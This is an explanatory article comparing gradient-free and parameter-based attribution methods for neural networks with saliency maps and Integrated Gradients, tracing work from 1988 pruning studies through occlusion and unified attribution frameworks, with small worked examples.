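# Gradient-free and parameter-based explanation methods for deep networks, compared with saliency maps and Integrated Gradients

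## What the methods compute, and how they differ

A deep neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as a score for the label "gazelle", through a long series of simple arithmetic operations. Training determines the details of these operations, but nobody can tell from them why one photograph scored high and another low. Most methods for explaining the output produce an attribution, which is a score for each input feature (such as a pixel or word) or each part of the network that measures how much it contributed to the output. The best-known methods, saliency maps and Integrated Gradients (IG), compute these scores from derivatives. Many others change the input or part of the network and measure how the output changes.

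### Networks, gradients and passes

A network is a function f(x; W). The input x is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of every pixel in an image. The weights W are the numbers, often many millions of them, that training adjusts and that stay fixed afterwards. The network has layers of units between its input and output. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and a constant, and applies a simple function to the total. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. When a network classifies images, f usually stands for the score of a single class.

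Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, the paper that introduced IG, give a network small enough to work through by hand. It has one input and one unit:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

Consider a network with one input feature, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). Its output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1 because the ReLU outputs 0 for every x ≥ 1. Since x is the only feature, it should get all the credit for the difference between f(0) = 0 and f(2) = 1.

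The gradient is the rate at which an output changes when an input or a weight changes by a very small amount. In this network the gradient with respect to x is 1 everywhere below x = 1 and 0 everywhere above it. (Exactly at 1 the curve has a kink and no single slope. Software picks a value, usually 0.)

The computation an explanation method needs is naturally measured in passes through the network. A forward pass computes the output once. A backward pass computes the output's gradients once, starting at the output and working back through the layers by the chain rule of calculus. A single backward pass gives the derivative for every input feature, which explains much of the appeal of gradients. For an image of 100 by 100 pixels, one backward pass covers all 10,000 pixels, whereas changing the pixels one at a time takes 10,000 forward passes. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI,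 Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) compares the methods more generally. Most gradient methods need a few passes, while methods that perturb the input directly need at least about one per feature.

### Saliency maps and SmoothGrad

The saliency map starts from an analogy with linear models. If a class score were just a weighted sum of pixel values, the size of each weight would measure the importance of its pixel. A deep network is far from linear, but close to any particular image a linear function approximates it, and the coefficients of that function are the gradient. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, therefore took the absolute gradient as the attribution:

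Mᵢ(x) = |∂f(x; W)/∂xᵢ|

For a colour image, a saliency map keeps the largest gradient magnitude across the three colour channels at each pixel. Computing the map takes one forward and one backward pass.

They also tested whether the maps could locate objects, by entering the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge, a contest on a large collection of labelled photographs. They drew boxes around objects, using the most salient pixels as a starting point. With five guesses allowed per image, their error rate was 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner, but the winning system had been trained on the localisation task and theirs only on image labels. The gradient therefore carries rough information about where an object is.

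In the one-unit network, the saliency at x = 2 is 0, so a saliency map would mark the network's only input as irrelevant. This problem is called saturation, where the output no longer responds to small changes in an input even though the input matters.

Saliency maps of real images also look speckled. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, proposed fixing this by adding random noise to each of several copies of the input, computing a map for each copy and averaging the maps.

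SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) × Σₖ M(x + εₖ), where each εₖ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ

M can be the gradient, with or without its sign, or another gradient-based explanation such as IG. Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in their survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, that the average of signed gradients is exactly the gradient of a blurred version of the network, while the average of absolute gradients is not the gradient of any such blurred network.

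Smilkov and colleagues found that noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values worked well, and that the maps changed little beyond 50 copies, which require 50 forward and 50 backward passes. They compared the maps by eye on a random sample of 200 images and judged SmoothGrad's more coherent than those of IG or the plain gradient. They acknowledged that no ground truth existed to score the maps against. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether the smoother maps are more accurate.

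Smoothing also does little to fix saturation. In the one-unit network with σ = 0.4, which is 20% of the distance from 0 to 2, a noisy copy of the input falls below 1, where the gradient is 1, only about 0.6% of the time. SmoothGrad therefore returns roughly 0.006 for a feature that should receive 1.

### Integrated Gradients

IG deals with saturation by looking at more than the input itself. It needs a baseline x′, a reference input that stands for absent information. Sundararajan and colleagues used a black image for pictures and, for text, a vector of zeros in place of the numbers that encode each word. IG averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input, then multiplies by the distance travelled in each feature:

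IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

For the one-unit network, the line runs from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, so its average is ½. Multiplying that average by 2 gives an attribution of 1.

The case for IG rests on axioms, properties that its inventors thought any attribution method should have.

- Sensitivity: if the input and the baseline differ in a single feature and the outputs differ, that feature gets a nonzero attribution.
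- Implementation invariance: two networks that give the same output for every input get the same attributions.
- Completeness: the attributions add up to f(x) − f(x′), the output at the input minus the output at the baseline.

The plain gradient breaks the sensitivity axiom, as the one-unit network shows. Rewriting that network as 1 − 2·ReLU(½ − ½x) illustrates implementation invariance. Every weight changes size, but the function stays the same, so IG still gives 1. Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, since integrating the gradient along the line from baseline to input gives the total change in output. Completeness also guarantees sensitivity, because when the input differs from the baseline in only one feature, that feature must receive the whole change. IG is the only method of its class that satisfies these axioms together with some further ones.

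Researchers still build on IG because of its completeness. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (Liu, Ganguli and colleagues, 2026) splits the IG integral into a separate contribution for each route a signal can take through the units from input to output. The contributions of all the routes that start at a pixel add up to that pixel's IG score.

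IG scores depend on the choice of baseline, because they compare the input with it. A feature that equals its baseline value gets a score of 0 even if the network relies on it, because the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) is 0. With a black baseline, for example, IG cannot highlight the black pixels of a black ball on a white background.

Nobody can solve the integral exactly for a typical large network by hand, so in practice a sum over m steps replaces it:

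IGᵢ(x) ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (1/m) × Σₖ₌₁ᵐ ∂f(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′))/∂xᵢ

Each step requires a forward and a backward pass. In the one-unit network, a single step evaluates the gradient at the input and gives 0, while five steps give 0.8, 21 give about 0.95 and 101 give 0.99. With a baseline of zero, one-step IG is the input multiplied by the gradient, which is a method in its own right.

Sundararajan and colleagues advise 20 to 300 steps, which they found enough to approximate the integral within 5%. For a translation network, which was more strongly nonlinear, they used 100 to 1,000. They also recommend adding up the attributions, comparing the total with f(x) − f(x′), and taking more steps if the two disagree. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that, for smooth functions, the gap between these two values equals the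 numerical error of the summed integral. This check can still miss errors in individual scores, because a score that is too high for one pixel can cancel a score that is too low for another.

The lower end of the advised range looks too low for large image networks. Swain and Singhi (2024), in *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation*, measured the gap on Inception v3, an image classifier from Google, over about 40,000 ImageNet pictures. It averaged 71% of the true difference at 16 steps, 37% at 32, 17% at 64 and 7% at 128. Errors in the individual scores can cancel when the scores are summed, so these figures are lower bounds on the total error in those scores. Part of the error comes from where the steps are placed. The gradients change fastest about a tenth of the way from black to the full image, when the picture becomes bright enough for the network to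 recognise. Placing more of the steps there cut the gap to 40% at 16 steps but made almost no difference at 128.

Language models have needed more steps. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) reports testing nine step counts between 100 and 1,500. The sums for the Falcon, Llama and Mistral models settled at around 500 steps. Qwen's settled more slowly, and the researchers used 1,000. *XU-RS* (2026) compares a prompt with 128 reference inputs. Of these, 123 took 512 steps each and the other five took 2,048, for a total of 73,216 gradient evaluations. IG takes less compute than some other methods, but it needs more than a few passes.

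### Two questions that sort the methods

The plainest alternative to a derivative is removal. Replace a feature by its baseline value, run the network again and subtract:

Rᵢ(x) = f(x) − f(x with xᵢ replaced by x′ᵢ)

In the one-unit network, removal gives f(2) − f(0) = 1, the same as IG. The two must agree there because only one feature can receive credit. With two features, they can differ. Sarpong and Commey use the product f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1), for which IG with a baseline of (0, 0) gives each feature ½. Removing either feature alone reduces the output from 1 to 0, so removal gives each feature 1, and the scores add up to twice the output. Removal is a reasonable way to measure what would happen without a feature, but its scores do not in general divide up a total.

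Many methods build on this idea. Occlusion, for example, covers one patch of an image at a time. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert and Lundberg, 2020) fits 26 existing methods into a single framework based on simulating the removal of features.

Methods can remove weights or internal units as well as parts of the input. Zhang and colleagues sort attribution methods by what receives the credit (input features, training data or components of the model) and by technique (perturbations, gradients or the fitting of a linear model). They note that linear fits such as LIME, which learns a simple model from the outputs for many altered inputs, are also a kind of perturbation. Attribution to training data is a separate subject. The remaining methods differ in what they change (the input, the weights or the internal units) and in whether they measure the effect by a finite change or by a derivative.

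The one-unit network f(x; w) = 1 − ReLU(1 + wx), with weight w = −1 and input x = 2, can illustrate every combination.

| What changes | Effect measured by a finite change | Effect measured by a derivative |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Move x from 2 to 0: the output falls by 1 (occlusion) | Gradient at x = 2: 0 (saliency map). Averaged from 0 to 2 and multiplied by 2: 1 (IG) |
| Weights | Set w to 0: the output falls by 1 (weight ablation) | Derivative with respect to w: 0 |
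| Internal units | Give the unit its value at the baseline, 1: the output falls by 1 (activation patching) | Derivative with respect to the unit, −1, times the change in the unit, −1: 1 (attribution patching) |

Saturation affects weights as well as inputs. The derivatives with respect to w and x are both 0 because the unit is off, and a small change to either leaves it off. The method in the bottom row avoids this problem because everything after the unit is linear, so a derivative taken at the unit's output predicts the finite change exactly. In a deep network, more nonlinear layers usually follow, and the prediction is only approximate. Attribution patching is still useful because it needs only two forward passes and one backward pass, regardless of the number of units, while patching units one by one takes a forward pass for each.

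The effect measured by a finite change depends on the choice of reference value. At x = 2 the unit already outputs 0, so setting it to zero, the most obvious way to remove it, changes nothing, and an experimenter could conclude that the unit plays no part. Setting it to its baseline value instead gives an effect of 1.

An explanation method can be gradient-free, parameter-based, both or neither. A gradient-free method computes attributions from outputs alone. A parameter-based method reads or perturbs the weights, or assigns attributions to them. Occlusion is gradient-free but not parameter-based. *NoiseGrad* (Bykov, Hedström and colleagues, 2021) multiplies the weights by random noise and averages the resulting explanations, which were saliency maps in the main experiments. It is parameter-based but still takes gradients with respect to the input in every noisy copy of the network. Setting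 a weight to zero and rerunning the network is both gradient-free and parameter-based, while Integrated Gradients is neither.

Some methods use both perturbation and gradients. One searches for the smallest part of an image whose removal most reduces the score. It tests a finite change to the input but uses gradients to search for that change. Sarpong and Commey classify it as a perturbation method, while Fel (2024), in *Sparks of Explainability*, a doctoral thesis on explaining vision models, classifies it as gradient-based. Both classifications are reasonable, since the first matters to someone who wants to know whether the method suffers from saturation and the second to someone who has no access to gradients.

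### Reasons for leaving the plain gradient

Saturation is the best understood of the motives. It also occurs in functions that, unlike the one-unit example, never become perfectly flat. Sarpong and Commey give the smooth curve f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x), whose output rises by 0.993 between x = 0 and x = 1 but whose gradient at x = 1 is only 0.034. Saturation rules out relying on the gradient at a single point, but it is a weak argument for giving up gradients altogether, because IG handles both examples correctly using only gradients.

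Gradients can be noisy. Smilkov and colleagues altered an image in steps so small that the first and last versions looked identical to a person. The network classified every version correctly, but the derivatives with respect to one pixel's colour values swung sharply, by amounts that were large compared with the biggest derivative anywhere in the image. This suggests that the gradient at any one point is a poor guide to what matters, though they did not claim to have settled the question, since scattered pixels might really be central to the network's decision. Sarpong and Commey add that gradients become more erratic as networks get deeper. One response is to average over noisy inputs, as in SmoothGrad, or over noisy weights, as in NoiseGrad. Another is to measure a finite change, because the difference between two outputs does not depend on the slope at either point.

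The remaining motive is practical, since gradients are not always available. A backward pass requires the network's weights and intermediate values, and a company that offers a model over the internet may return only its outputs. Some models, such as collections of decision trees, have no useful gradient. Occlusion and its relatives work in all these cases because they only need to submit inputs and read the results, but they require many more passes through the model. According to Fel, RISE, a method that covers random parts of an image, needs about 8,000 forward passes for one explanation, whereas a saliency map needs one forward and one backward pass. Lack of access cannot motivate parameter-based methods, however, because anyone able to alter a network's weights can usually compute its gradients too. These methods are therefore worth using only if they reveal something that the gradients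 do not.

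## Weights, removal and derivatives in small networks, 1988 to 2004

Before deep learning, researchers compared weights, removal and derivatives as ways to explain a network. Their networks typically had a few inputs, one layer of hidden units (the units between input and output) and one output. At that size, trying every method on the same network took little computation, and researchers could sometimes know the correct explanation in advance.

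### Removing a unit and estimating the damage

In *Skeletonization* (1988), Mozer and Smolensky aimed to remove the unimportant units from trained networks, partly so that a person could describe what remained in a few rules. They gave four reasons why the size of a unit's outgoing weights is an unreliable measure of its importance. The effects of several large weights can cancel. The units that receive the signal may be saturated, or may have only small outgoing weights themselves. And a unit whose activity hardly varies can be replaced by a constant, even if its weights are large.

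They measured the effect of removal instead. The relevance of unit i, which can be an input or a hidden unit, is

ρᵢ = E(without unit i) − E(with unit i)

where E is the network's error added up over all the training examples. This is an ablation score for the network as a whole. It does not explain any single output, as a saliency map does.

With n units and p training examples, computing every ρᵢ takes on the order of n × p forward passes. A network with 1,000 units and 10,000 examples would need ten million. Mozer and Smolensky therefore looked for an approximation. They imagined a gate αᵢ on each unit, which multiplies the unit's activity before it reaches the next layer:

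oⱼ = g(Σᵢ wⱼᵢ αᵢ oᵢ)

Here oᵢ is the activity of unit i, wⱼᵢ is the weight from unit i to unit j, and g is an S-shaped function. A gate of 1 leaves the unit alone and a gate of 0 removes it, so ρᵢ is the change in error as αᵢ goes from 1 to 0. If the error changed at a constant rate along the way, its slope at αᵢ = 1 would be enough to predict the whole change:

ρᵢ ≈ −∂E/∂αᵢ, evaluated at αᵢ = 1

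One forward and one backward pass per example give this derivative for every unit, which reduces the ten million passes to 20,000. The gates stay at 1, so the network can be built without them. By the chain rule, the derivative with respect to a gate equals the unit's activity times the derivative with respect to that activity. For an input unit, the score is therefore the input times the gradient, except that the gradient is of the error instead of the class score and the sign is reversed. Researchers now apply the same approximation to the internal units of language models.

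The derivative fluctuated strongly during training, so Mozer and Smolensky smoothed it with a running average weighted 80% to the old value and 20% to the new one.

### Four inputs, one of them sufficient

Their simplest test had four inputs, A to D, one hidden unit and one output, with every value either −1 or 1. Input A always matched the output across the ten training examples, so A alone was enough to predict it. B and C matched the output only partly, and D not at all. The scores are averages over 100 networks with different random starting weights.

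| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the output | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Weight to the hidden unit | 3.15 | 1.23 | 0.83 | −0.01 |
| Increase in error on removal | 5.36 | under 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Derivative score | 0.46 | −0.03 | 0.01 | −0.02 |

Training adjusts each weight according to how well its input correlates with the remaining error. Input B correlates fairly well with the error at the start, so it acquires some weight, and ordinary training does not remove that weight once input A has made it unnecessary.

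Removing B, by contrast, tests whether the network can do without it. In a network with these average weights, B, C and D together can push the hidden unit by at most 2.07, while A pushes it by 3.15. Unless the unit's constant term is large, A alone determines which way the unit goes, and losing B changes almost nothing, even though someone reading the weights would have credited B with more than a third of A's importance.

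The derivative correctly ranks A far ahead of three negligible inputs, which is the part of the ranking that matters. But it greatly underestimates the damage, giving 0.46 when the true value is 5.36. This is probably due to saturation, since a trained network's output lies close to its target, on the flat part of the S-shaped curve.

A harder test used a puzzle about trains, each described by seven features and labelled as heading east or west. Either of two pairs of features is enough to tell the directions apart, but six of the seven features correlate with the label, and an ordinary network used nearly all of them. Mozer and Smolensky trained the network, removed the input with the lowest derivative score, retrained, and repeated until two inputs were left. In all 100 runs, the remaining inputs were one of the two sufficient pairs. Removing inputs at random would succeed 9.5% of the time,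 since 2 of the 21 possible pairs work, and the other trimming procedures they tried succeeded in 50% to 90% of runs.

This is strong evidence that the score is useful for trimming, but weaker evidence that it explains the original network, which used nearly every feature and was changed by five rounds of retraining. The surviving pair is sufficient for the task, but the original network may have followed a different rule.

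### When the slope misleads

The derivative scores above depend on which error function is differentiated. Networks of the time usually learned by minimising the squared error, Σ(t − o)², where t is the target and o the output. Mozer and Smolensky also trained with it, but computed relevance from the absolute error, Σ|t − o|, in a separate backward pass.

For example, suppose a single unit has the output tanh(2α), where α is the gate and tanh is an S-shaped function running from −1 to 1, and the target is 1. The output is 0.964 with the gate open (α = 1) and 0 with it closed (α = 0).

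| Error function | True increase on removal | Derivative score |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute | 0.964 | 0.141 |
| Squared | 0.999 | 0.010 |

Both derivatives are too small because the unit is nearly saturated. The derivative of the squared error is much smaller because it also contains the factor (t − o), which is close to zero when the network has learned the example.

This shrinkage can change the ranking of units because it does not affect them all equally. Mozer and Smolensky showed this with a task in which the output had to be on whenever inputs A and B were both on, and also when all four inputs were off. In trained networks with two hidden units, one unit handled the rule and the other the exception. The rule alone gets 15 of the 16 possible inputs right, so its unit should score higher. It did when the scores were computed with the absolute error (1.49 against 0.17), but the squared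 error reversed the order, giving 0.029 for the rule unit and 0.033 for the exception unit.

The networks always learned the exceptional example last. When training stopped, its error was still noticeably larger than the errors on the other fifteen, so the factor (t − o) let that one example dominate the score. The score failed because the derivative of the squared error contains this factor, which does not appear when a unit is actually removed.

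Closing a unit's gate slightly has the same effect as shrinking all its outgoing weights slightly. Training continues until small changes to the weights no longer reduce the error, so if training is perfect, the slope of the training error with respect to every hidden unit's gate ends at zero, whether the unit is vital or useless.

Optimal brain damage, a method by Yann Le Cun, John Denker and Sara Solla, uses the curvature of the error to score individual weights. If the slope is zero, the leading-order estimate of the increase in error from setting a weight w to zero is ½hw², where h is the second derivative of the error with respect to w. Computing h for every weight takes about as long as one round of ordinary training. The formula ignores interactions between weights. A successor called optimal brain surgeon includes them but requires a much larger calculation. Reed and Marks (1999)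 explain optimal brain damage alongside skeletonization in their neural network textbook, *Neural Smithing*.

Reed and Marks object that slope and curvature at a point describe only the effect of small changes, and deleting a weight can be a large one. They tested this on a network with ten inputs, three hidden units and ten outputs by deleting weights and comparing the actual increase in error with the predicted one. Before any pruning, when the network still had weights to spare, low scores predicted low damage reasonably well. After partial pruning they were less reliable, even with retraining and recomputed scores, and deleting some low-scoring weights did much more damage than deleting higher-scoring ones.

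Another method they describe, due to Ehud Karnin, does not rely on the end point at all. It adds up the effect of a weight's changes over the whole of training:

Sensitivity ≈ −Σ (∂E/∂w × Δw) × w_final / (w_final − w_initial)

Each term in the sum is the slope at one training step times the distance the weight moved. The last factor scales the total from the distance the weight travelled to the full distance between zero and its final value. Training computes all these quantities anyway, so the scores need no additional passes. Integrated Gradients deals with saturation in a similar way, by adding up slopes along a path, but its path runs through inputs rather than through weights as in Karnin's method.

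### Scores computed from the weights alone

Scientists who used networks to analyse data often preferred simpler methods, and two formulas became popular for networks with one hidden layer. In these formulas, wᵢₖ is the weight from input i to hidden unit k, and vₖ is the weight from that unit to the output.

Garson's algorithm, which G. David Garson published in 1991, divides the credit for each hidden unit among the inputs in proportion to the absolute size of their weights, then adds up the shares:

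Gᵢ = Σₖ ( |wᵢₖvₖ| / Σₘ |wₘₖvₖ| )

Dividing by the total over all inputs turns the scores into percentages. The connection weight approach, which Julian Olden and Donald Jackson proposed in 2002, keeps the signs and divides by nothing:

Cᵢ = Σₖ wᵢₖvₖ

Neither formula needs a single forward pass. To see how they differ, take a network with two inputs and two hidden units:

f(x₁, x₂) = g(x₁ + x₂) − g(x₁)

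Input x₁ has a weight of 1 to both hidden units, x₂ has a weight of 1 to the first and 0 to the second, and the output weights are 1 and −1 respectively. If g leaves its argument unchanged, the network is linear, x₁ cancels and f = x₂. The connection weights are 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0 for x₁ and 1 for x₂, which match the coefficients in f. Garson's algorithm gives x₁ half the credit for the first hidden unit and all the credit for the second, or 75% overall, and gives x₂ only 25%, even though x₁ has no effect on the output.

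*Migrating from partial least squares discriminant analysis to artificial neural networks* (Mendez, Broadhurst and Reinke, 2020) shows that a network with linear units is a linear regression and that its connection weights are the regression coefficients. This helps explain why connection weights succeed here.

Another peculiarity of Garson's formula is that the output weight vₖ cancels out, because it is in both the numerator and the denominator, as the simplified version in *Construction of a Robust Cofactor Self-Sufficient Bienzyme Biocatalytic System for Dye Decolorization* shows. A hidden unit with almost no influence on the output therefore counts as much as any other. If the output weight of −1 in the example shrank to −0.001, the two inputs would matter almost equally, but the formula would still give 75% and 25%.

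Some researchers use a version that multiplies each share by |vₖ|. *Prediction of phenolic compounds and glucose content from dilute inorganic acid pretreatment* uses it to rank the factors in a chemical process. This version fixes the fault but violates implementation invariance, one of the axioms behind Integrated Gradients. In the linear example, multiplying the weight into the second hidden unit by 10 and dividing its output weight by 10 leaves the function unchanged but lowers the score of x₁ from 75% to about 55%.

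### Two contests among ecologists

Ecologists were using neural networks to predict quantities such as fish populations and wanted to know which habitat features mattered. In *Review and comparison of methods to study the contribution of variables* (2003), Gevrey, Dimopoulos and Lek tried seven methods on networks that predicted the density of brown trout nests from stream characteristics.

| Method | Procedure | Result |
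|---|---|---|
| Partial derivatives | Differentiate the output with respect to each input | Most useful, with the most complete results |
| Profile | Vary one input and hold the others fixed | Next best, showing the shape of each effect |
| Perturb | Disturb one input | Good ranking, but unstable |
| Weights | Apply a simplified form of Garson's algorithm | Good ranking, but unstable |
| Improved stepwise, version a | Delete an input and its weights from the trained network | Differences between inputs not clear enough |
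| Improved stepwise, version b | Hold an input at its mean in the trained network | Identical to version a |
| Classical stepwise | Add or drop inputs and compare the errors | Poorest |

A year later, Olden, Joy and Death (2004) objected in *An accurate comparison of methods for quantifying variable importance* that field data cannot show which method is accurate, because nobody knows the true importance of a stream's characteristics. They simulated data with relationships they had chosen, trained networks on it and compared each method's ranking of the inputs with the true one. The average similarity was 0.92 for connection weights and between 0.28 and 0.74 for the other methods. Only connection weights consistently ranked all the inputs correctly. Garson's algorithm, the method ecologists used most, came last.

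The 2003 and 2004 comparisons conflict less than they seem to. Connection weights, the method that performed best in 2004, was not tested in 2003, when the method called "Weights" was Garson's. The two studies also used different criteria. Gevrey and colleagues preferred partial derivatives in 2003 because they gave the most complete results, including how an input's effect changes over its range, which a ranking cannot show. But the studies do disagree about derivatives, which performed clearly worse in 2004, when methods were tested on recovering a known ranking.

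Even a known ranking is an imperfect test of an explanation, because the ranking describes the data and the explanation should describe the network. The four-input test shows how much the two can differ. If Mozer and Smolensky had defined true importance as correlation with the output, B would have deserved a substantial score, and the weights would have outperformed removal. A method can match the simulated truth because it reflects the statistics of the data, or miss it because it accurately describes a network that learned something else. The figure of 0.92 is good evidence for ecologists who want to learn about streams, but weak evidence of faithfulness, meaning how well an attribution matches what the network computes.

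Random initial weights also affect importance scores. In *Extracting the contribution of independent variables in neural network models*, De Oña and Garrido (2014) trained 50 networks that differed only in those weights. The networks predicted overall satisfaction from twelve aspects of service, using a survey of 858 bus passengers in Granada. Under connection weights and partial derivatives, the importance of almost any aspect could fall anywhere from 0% to 100%, depending on the network. Perturbing the inputs gave somewhat narrower ranges. A comparison using one network per method could therefore easily have favored any of the methods. When they averaged each method's scores over the 50 networks, all four methods they tested ranked frequency, speed and information highest, in that order.

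These results also count against a claim by Pizarroso, Portela and Muñoz (2022), who present *NeuralSens*, a software package for computing derivatives. They argue that a network's derivatives will be the same however it was trained, as long as it predicts accurately enough. Most of the Granada networks were more than 95% accurate, yet their partial derivatives varied more than any other score. Accuracy on 858 examples fixes the outputs at those points, but the slopes there can still vary considerably, especially when the inputs are correlated and one can stand in for another.

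Fischer (2015), in *How to determine the unique contributions of input-variables*, criticised the design of most earlier comparisons, ran a new simulation and found Garson's algorithm preferable to connection weights in every sample. The 2004 comparison had favoured connection weights. The safest interpretation is that the outcome depends on how importance is defined in the simulated data, so neither formula can be recommended for general use.

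### Why products of weights do not scale

Garson designed his algorithm for a single hidden layer. The connection weights method extends to more layers by multiplying the weights along every route from an input to the output and adding the products. The widely available program NeuralNetTools offers this for any number of layers, as described in its documentation, *Variable importance using connection weights*. The result is easy to compute but loses its meaning when the units are nonlinear.

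In the two-input example, let g be ReLU, so that f = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁). For the input (−1, 2), the output is 1. Setting x₁ to 0 raises the output to 2, so x₁ affects it even though its connection weight is 0. The weight products along the two paths from x₁ cancel, but at this input the second hidden unit is off, so its path does not offset the first.

The derivative handles this correctly because it includes the slope sₖ(x) of each hidden unit at the input in question:

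∂f/∂xᵢ = Σₖ wᵢₖ sₖ(x) vₖ

A ReLU unit has a slope of 1 when it is on and 0 when it is off, so the derivative for x₁ is 1 here. Connection weights use the same formula but set every slope to 1 for every input. A unit that never switches on therefore still contributes its full product. Mozer and Smolensky warned about a version of this problem in 1988, when they discussed inactive and saturated units.

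The error compounds with depth. If half the units in each of ten hidden layers are off for a given input, only one route in 1,024 is open, so almost all the terms in the sum of products come from routes that carry no signal. Which routes are open also changes with the input. In an earlier attempt at deeper networks, in 1997, Tamás Gedeon used only the weights from the inputs to the first two hidden layers, for simplicity and speed. According to *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure* (2018), even that can be slow in large networks.

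A score that ignores the input would be of little use for photographs. In a table of streams, the depth column means the same thing in every row, so it makes sense to ask how important depth is overall. But a given pixel may show a gazelle in one photograph and grass in the next, so explaining an image classifier takes a separate set of scores for each photograph. Derivatives and removal can provide these, unlike a fixed product of weights.

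## Covering parts of the input, 2013 to 2017

In late 2013, two research groups analyzed deep image classifiers they had trained on more than a million ImageNet photographs in 1,000 classes. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) removed parts of a photograph by covering them, then ran the network again. Simonyan and colleagues used derivatives to compute the saliency map.

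### The grey square

Zeiler and Fergus wanted to know whether a classifier recognises an object itself or relies on its surroundings. They slid a grey square across the photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. This method, called occlusion, applies the removal formula to a whole patch P, with grey as the replacement value:

R_P(x) = f(x) − f(x with the pixels in P replaced by grey)

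They published results for three photographs, including one of a Pomeranian with a ball. When the square covered the dog's face, the probability of "Pomeranian" dropped sharply and the most probable label became "tennis ball". Another photograph showed a car with lettering on it. The strongest response in the last convolutional layer was to the lettering, but covering a wheel lowered the probability of the correct label the most. A strong internal response is therefore not a reliable sign of what the output depends on, much as large weights were not in the networks of 1988.

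A saliency map shows where a tiny change to a pixel would affect the score most, and occlusion shows where losing a whole region would. Simonyan and colleagues had better evidence for saliency maps, since they entered a public contest, while Zeiler and Fergus showed three examples of occlusion. But an occlusion score is easier to interpret because it is an observed fall in the output.

The heatmap depends heavily on the size of the square. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, covered one photograph with squares of several sizes, and only the larger ones gave a heatmap centred on the main subject. This is probably because neighbouring pixels carry almost the same information, so covering one of them has little effect. A large square covers them together, but it locates the effect less precisely.

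The size of the covered squares also determines how much computation occlusion takes. In *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020) used squares of 32 by 32 pixels and moved them 16 pixels at a time, which requires 169 forward passes for an image of 224 by 224 pixels. Covering one pixel at a time would take 50,176 passes, about 300 times as many. On VGG-16, a standard image classifier, they computed 2.4 occlusion maps per second, compared with 5.8 for IG. The comparison favours IG because they used only 25 gradient evaluations per explanation. If the time grows in proportion, using 128 evaluations would reduce IG to about 1.1 explanations per second, slower than occlusion with these squares.

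### One form for several methods

Ancona and colleagues showed that occlusion and four gradient-based methods have the same basic form. Two of the four belong to a family of methods that pass the output score backwards through the network, layer by layer, dividing it among the units below. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the score in proportion to each unit's contribution. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) introduced DeepLIFT, which divides the difference between the network's output for the input and its output for a baseline.

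With a baseline of zero, every method's score for feature i is xᵢ times some version of the slope:

| Method | What multiplies xᵢ |
|---|---|
| Gradient × input | The slope at the input |
| Integrated Gradients | The average slope as all features grow together from zero |
| Occlusion of one feature | The average slope as feature i grows from zero and the others stay at their full values |
| LRP (basic version) | The slope at the input, with each unit's own slope replaced by its output divided by its input |
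| DeepLIFT (basic version) | The same, but using the changes in the unit's output and input since the baseline |

Occlusion belongs in the table because the change in output when part of the input is covered equals the average slope along the straight line between the original and covered inputs, times the distance between them. Subtracting the two outputs gives this change without computing the slope.

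The saliency map is missing because it does not multiply the slope by the input. Ancona and colleagues explain the difference with an investor who puts $100,000 in one investment and $1,000 in a second, and whose capital in ten years will be 1.05x₁ + 10x₂. The slopes, 1.05 and 10, show that an extra dollar would earn more in the second investment. Multiplying the slopes by the amounts invested gives each investment's contribution to the final $115,000, which is $105,000 from the first and $10,000 from the second. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, point out that a linear classifier's slopes are the same for every photograph, so they cannot show what mattered in a particular one. Connection weights have the same limitation.

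### When features act together

In a linear model, all five methods in the table give the same scores. The scores differ when the effect of one feature depends on another. Two small functions, both evaluated at the input (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0), illustrate the differences.

When x₁ and x₂ are both 1, either feature alone is enough for min(1, x₁ + x₂) to reach its full output of 1. Covering x₁ leaves min(1, 0 + 1) = 1, so occlusion gives x₁ a score of 0, and likewise x₂. IG follows the line (α, α), along which the output is min(1, 2α). The slope for each feature is 1 until α reaches ½ and 0 after that, so its average is ½ and each feature scores ½. Shrikumar and colleagues use a network of this form to show that saturation can make occlusion, like the gradient, give no credit to features that matter.

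The function max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) outputs 1 when both features are 1 and 0 when either is covered, so occlusion gives each feature a score of 1. Along IG's line, the slope for each feature is 0 in the first half and 1 in the second, so IG gives each feature ½. These scores match those for the product x₁x₂ earlier.

| | min(1, x₁ + x₂): either is enough | max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1): both are needed |
|---|---|---|
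| Gradient at the input | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Occlusion of one feature | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Integrated Gradients | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ |
| Fall when both are covered | 1 | 1 |

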